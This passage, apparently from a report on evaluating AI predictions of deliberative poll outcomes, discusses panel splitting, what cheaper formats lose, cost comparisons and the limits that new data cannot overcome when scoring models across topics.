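By this measure, the model came close to the limit only on city–county differences. Noise alone doesn't seem to explain its poor result on ideology, since a perfect forecast could still have scored about 0.72.

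The tester should split the panel by discussion group, because members of a group influence each other, and dividing them between the halves will make the halves agree too closely. Splitting by group still misses the effect of anything that influenced the whole event, such as an unusually persuasive expert or a news story that weekend. An organiser who can afford to repeat one topic with a second panel would learn how large those effects are.

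### What cheaper formats lose

Published totals for the cost of a deliberation are hard to find, and survey prices give only a lower bound. QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) mentions a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. At that rate, surveying 500 participants and 500 controls twice would cost tens of thousands of dollars per round, excluding the deliberation itself. Payments to respondents may be a small part of this cost. Pew Research Center pays members of its standing panel an average of $11 per survey.

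| Format | Main costs beyond the questionnaires | What it loses as a stand-in for reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend in person | Travel, hotels, a venue and moderators for about 42 groups of 12 | People who can't spare the weekend, and any change that takes longer |
| Online sessions | Moderators or software, technical support, payment for several hours | Informal conversation, and often time with experts |
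| Short written exercise | Writing and checking the materials | Discussion, and probably most of the change |

An organiser can make a deliberation much shorter and simpler. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes an online assembly held in Britain in 2023, in which a representative sample met in groups of four or five for an hour a week over three weeks. They spent about 15 minutes on each of nine questions, with no fact-finding or expert testimony. Such a panel can show what people think after a short, structured conversation, but not what they would think after learning facts that nobody in the group knew.

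Short written exercises cost the least. Their standard errors also need no adjustment for discussion groups, so with 500 people the standard error is 0.11 instead of 0.14. But the added precision helps little if opinions hardly change, as in Kneer and colleagues' experiments on brief reflection, because a model could score well by always predicting "no change".

Cheap formats are still useful for covering more topics, provided the tester checks them against expensive ones. An organiser could run a weekend poll on two or three topics and a short online version on the same topics with different people. If opinions shift similarly in both, it is reasonable to use the online format to test predictions on dozens of other topics. Otherwise, the scores on those other topics apply only to short online discussions.

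### What new data can't fix

A prediction made before the event can still draw on the results of similar panels. The tester should therefore register, as one of the baselines, a forecast based only on those results.

Questions that nobody has polled or deliberated on are likely to be obscure, local or very new, and a model may predict them less well than the questions governments usually put to panels. A low score would then underestimate the model's accuracy on ordinary topics. Including some familiar questions and reporting their scores separately would show how large the difference is.

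A large panel also can't make up for a small number of topics. Five hundred people can measure opinion on one local planning dispute quite precisely, but for judging a model, that dispute is close to a single observation, and a model that predicts it correctly may have been lucky. Since a serious comparison needs dozens of topics, organisers would have to pool events over several years, and the models would change in the meantime. GPT-4.1 was about 15 months old when Bafna and colleagues registered its predictions. Testers can add newer models at each event, but they shouldn't combine the scores of different models as if they came from one.

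Some questions may need more deliberation than any panel can give them. Surveying participants at several points can help show whether opinion is still changing when the panel ends. If it is, the final result depends on when the organiser stopped. In the Shin-Kori panel, support for resuming construction hardly changed during the final three-day session, so overall opinion had apparently settled, although individual changes could have cancelled out.

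More time might solve the problem for a dispute over a power station. It is less likely to help with a question such as how much people today should sacrifice for those who will live in a thousand years, which philosophers still disagree about after spending their careers on it. Researchers can record what panel members believe after a weekend or a year and check a model's predictions against that, but they can't validate a prediction of what the members would endorse once they had thought the matter through, even one registered years in advance, because no one has observed that outcome.
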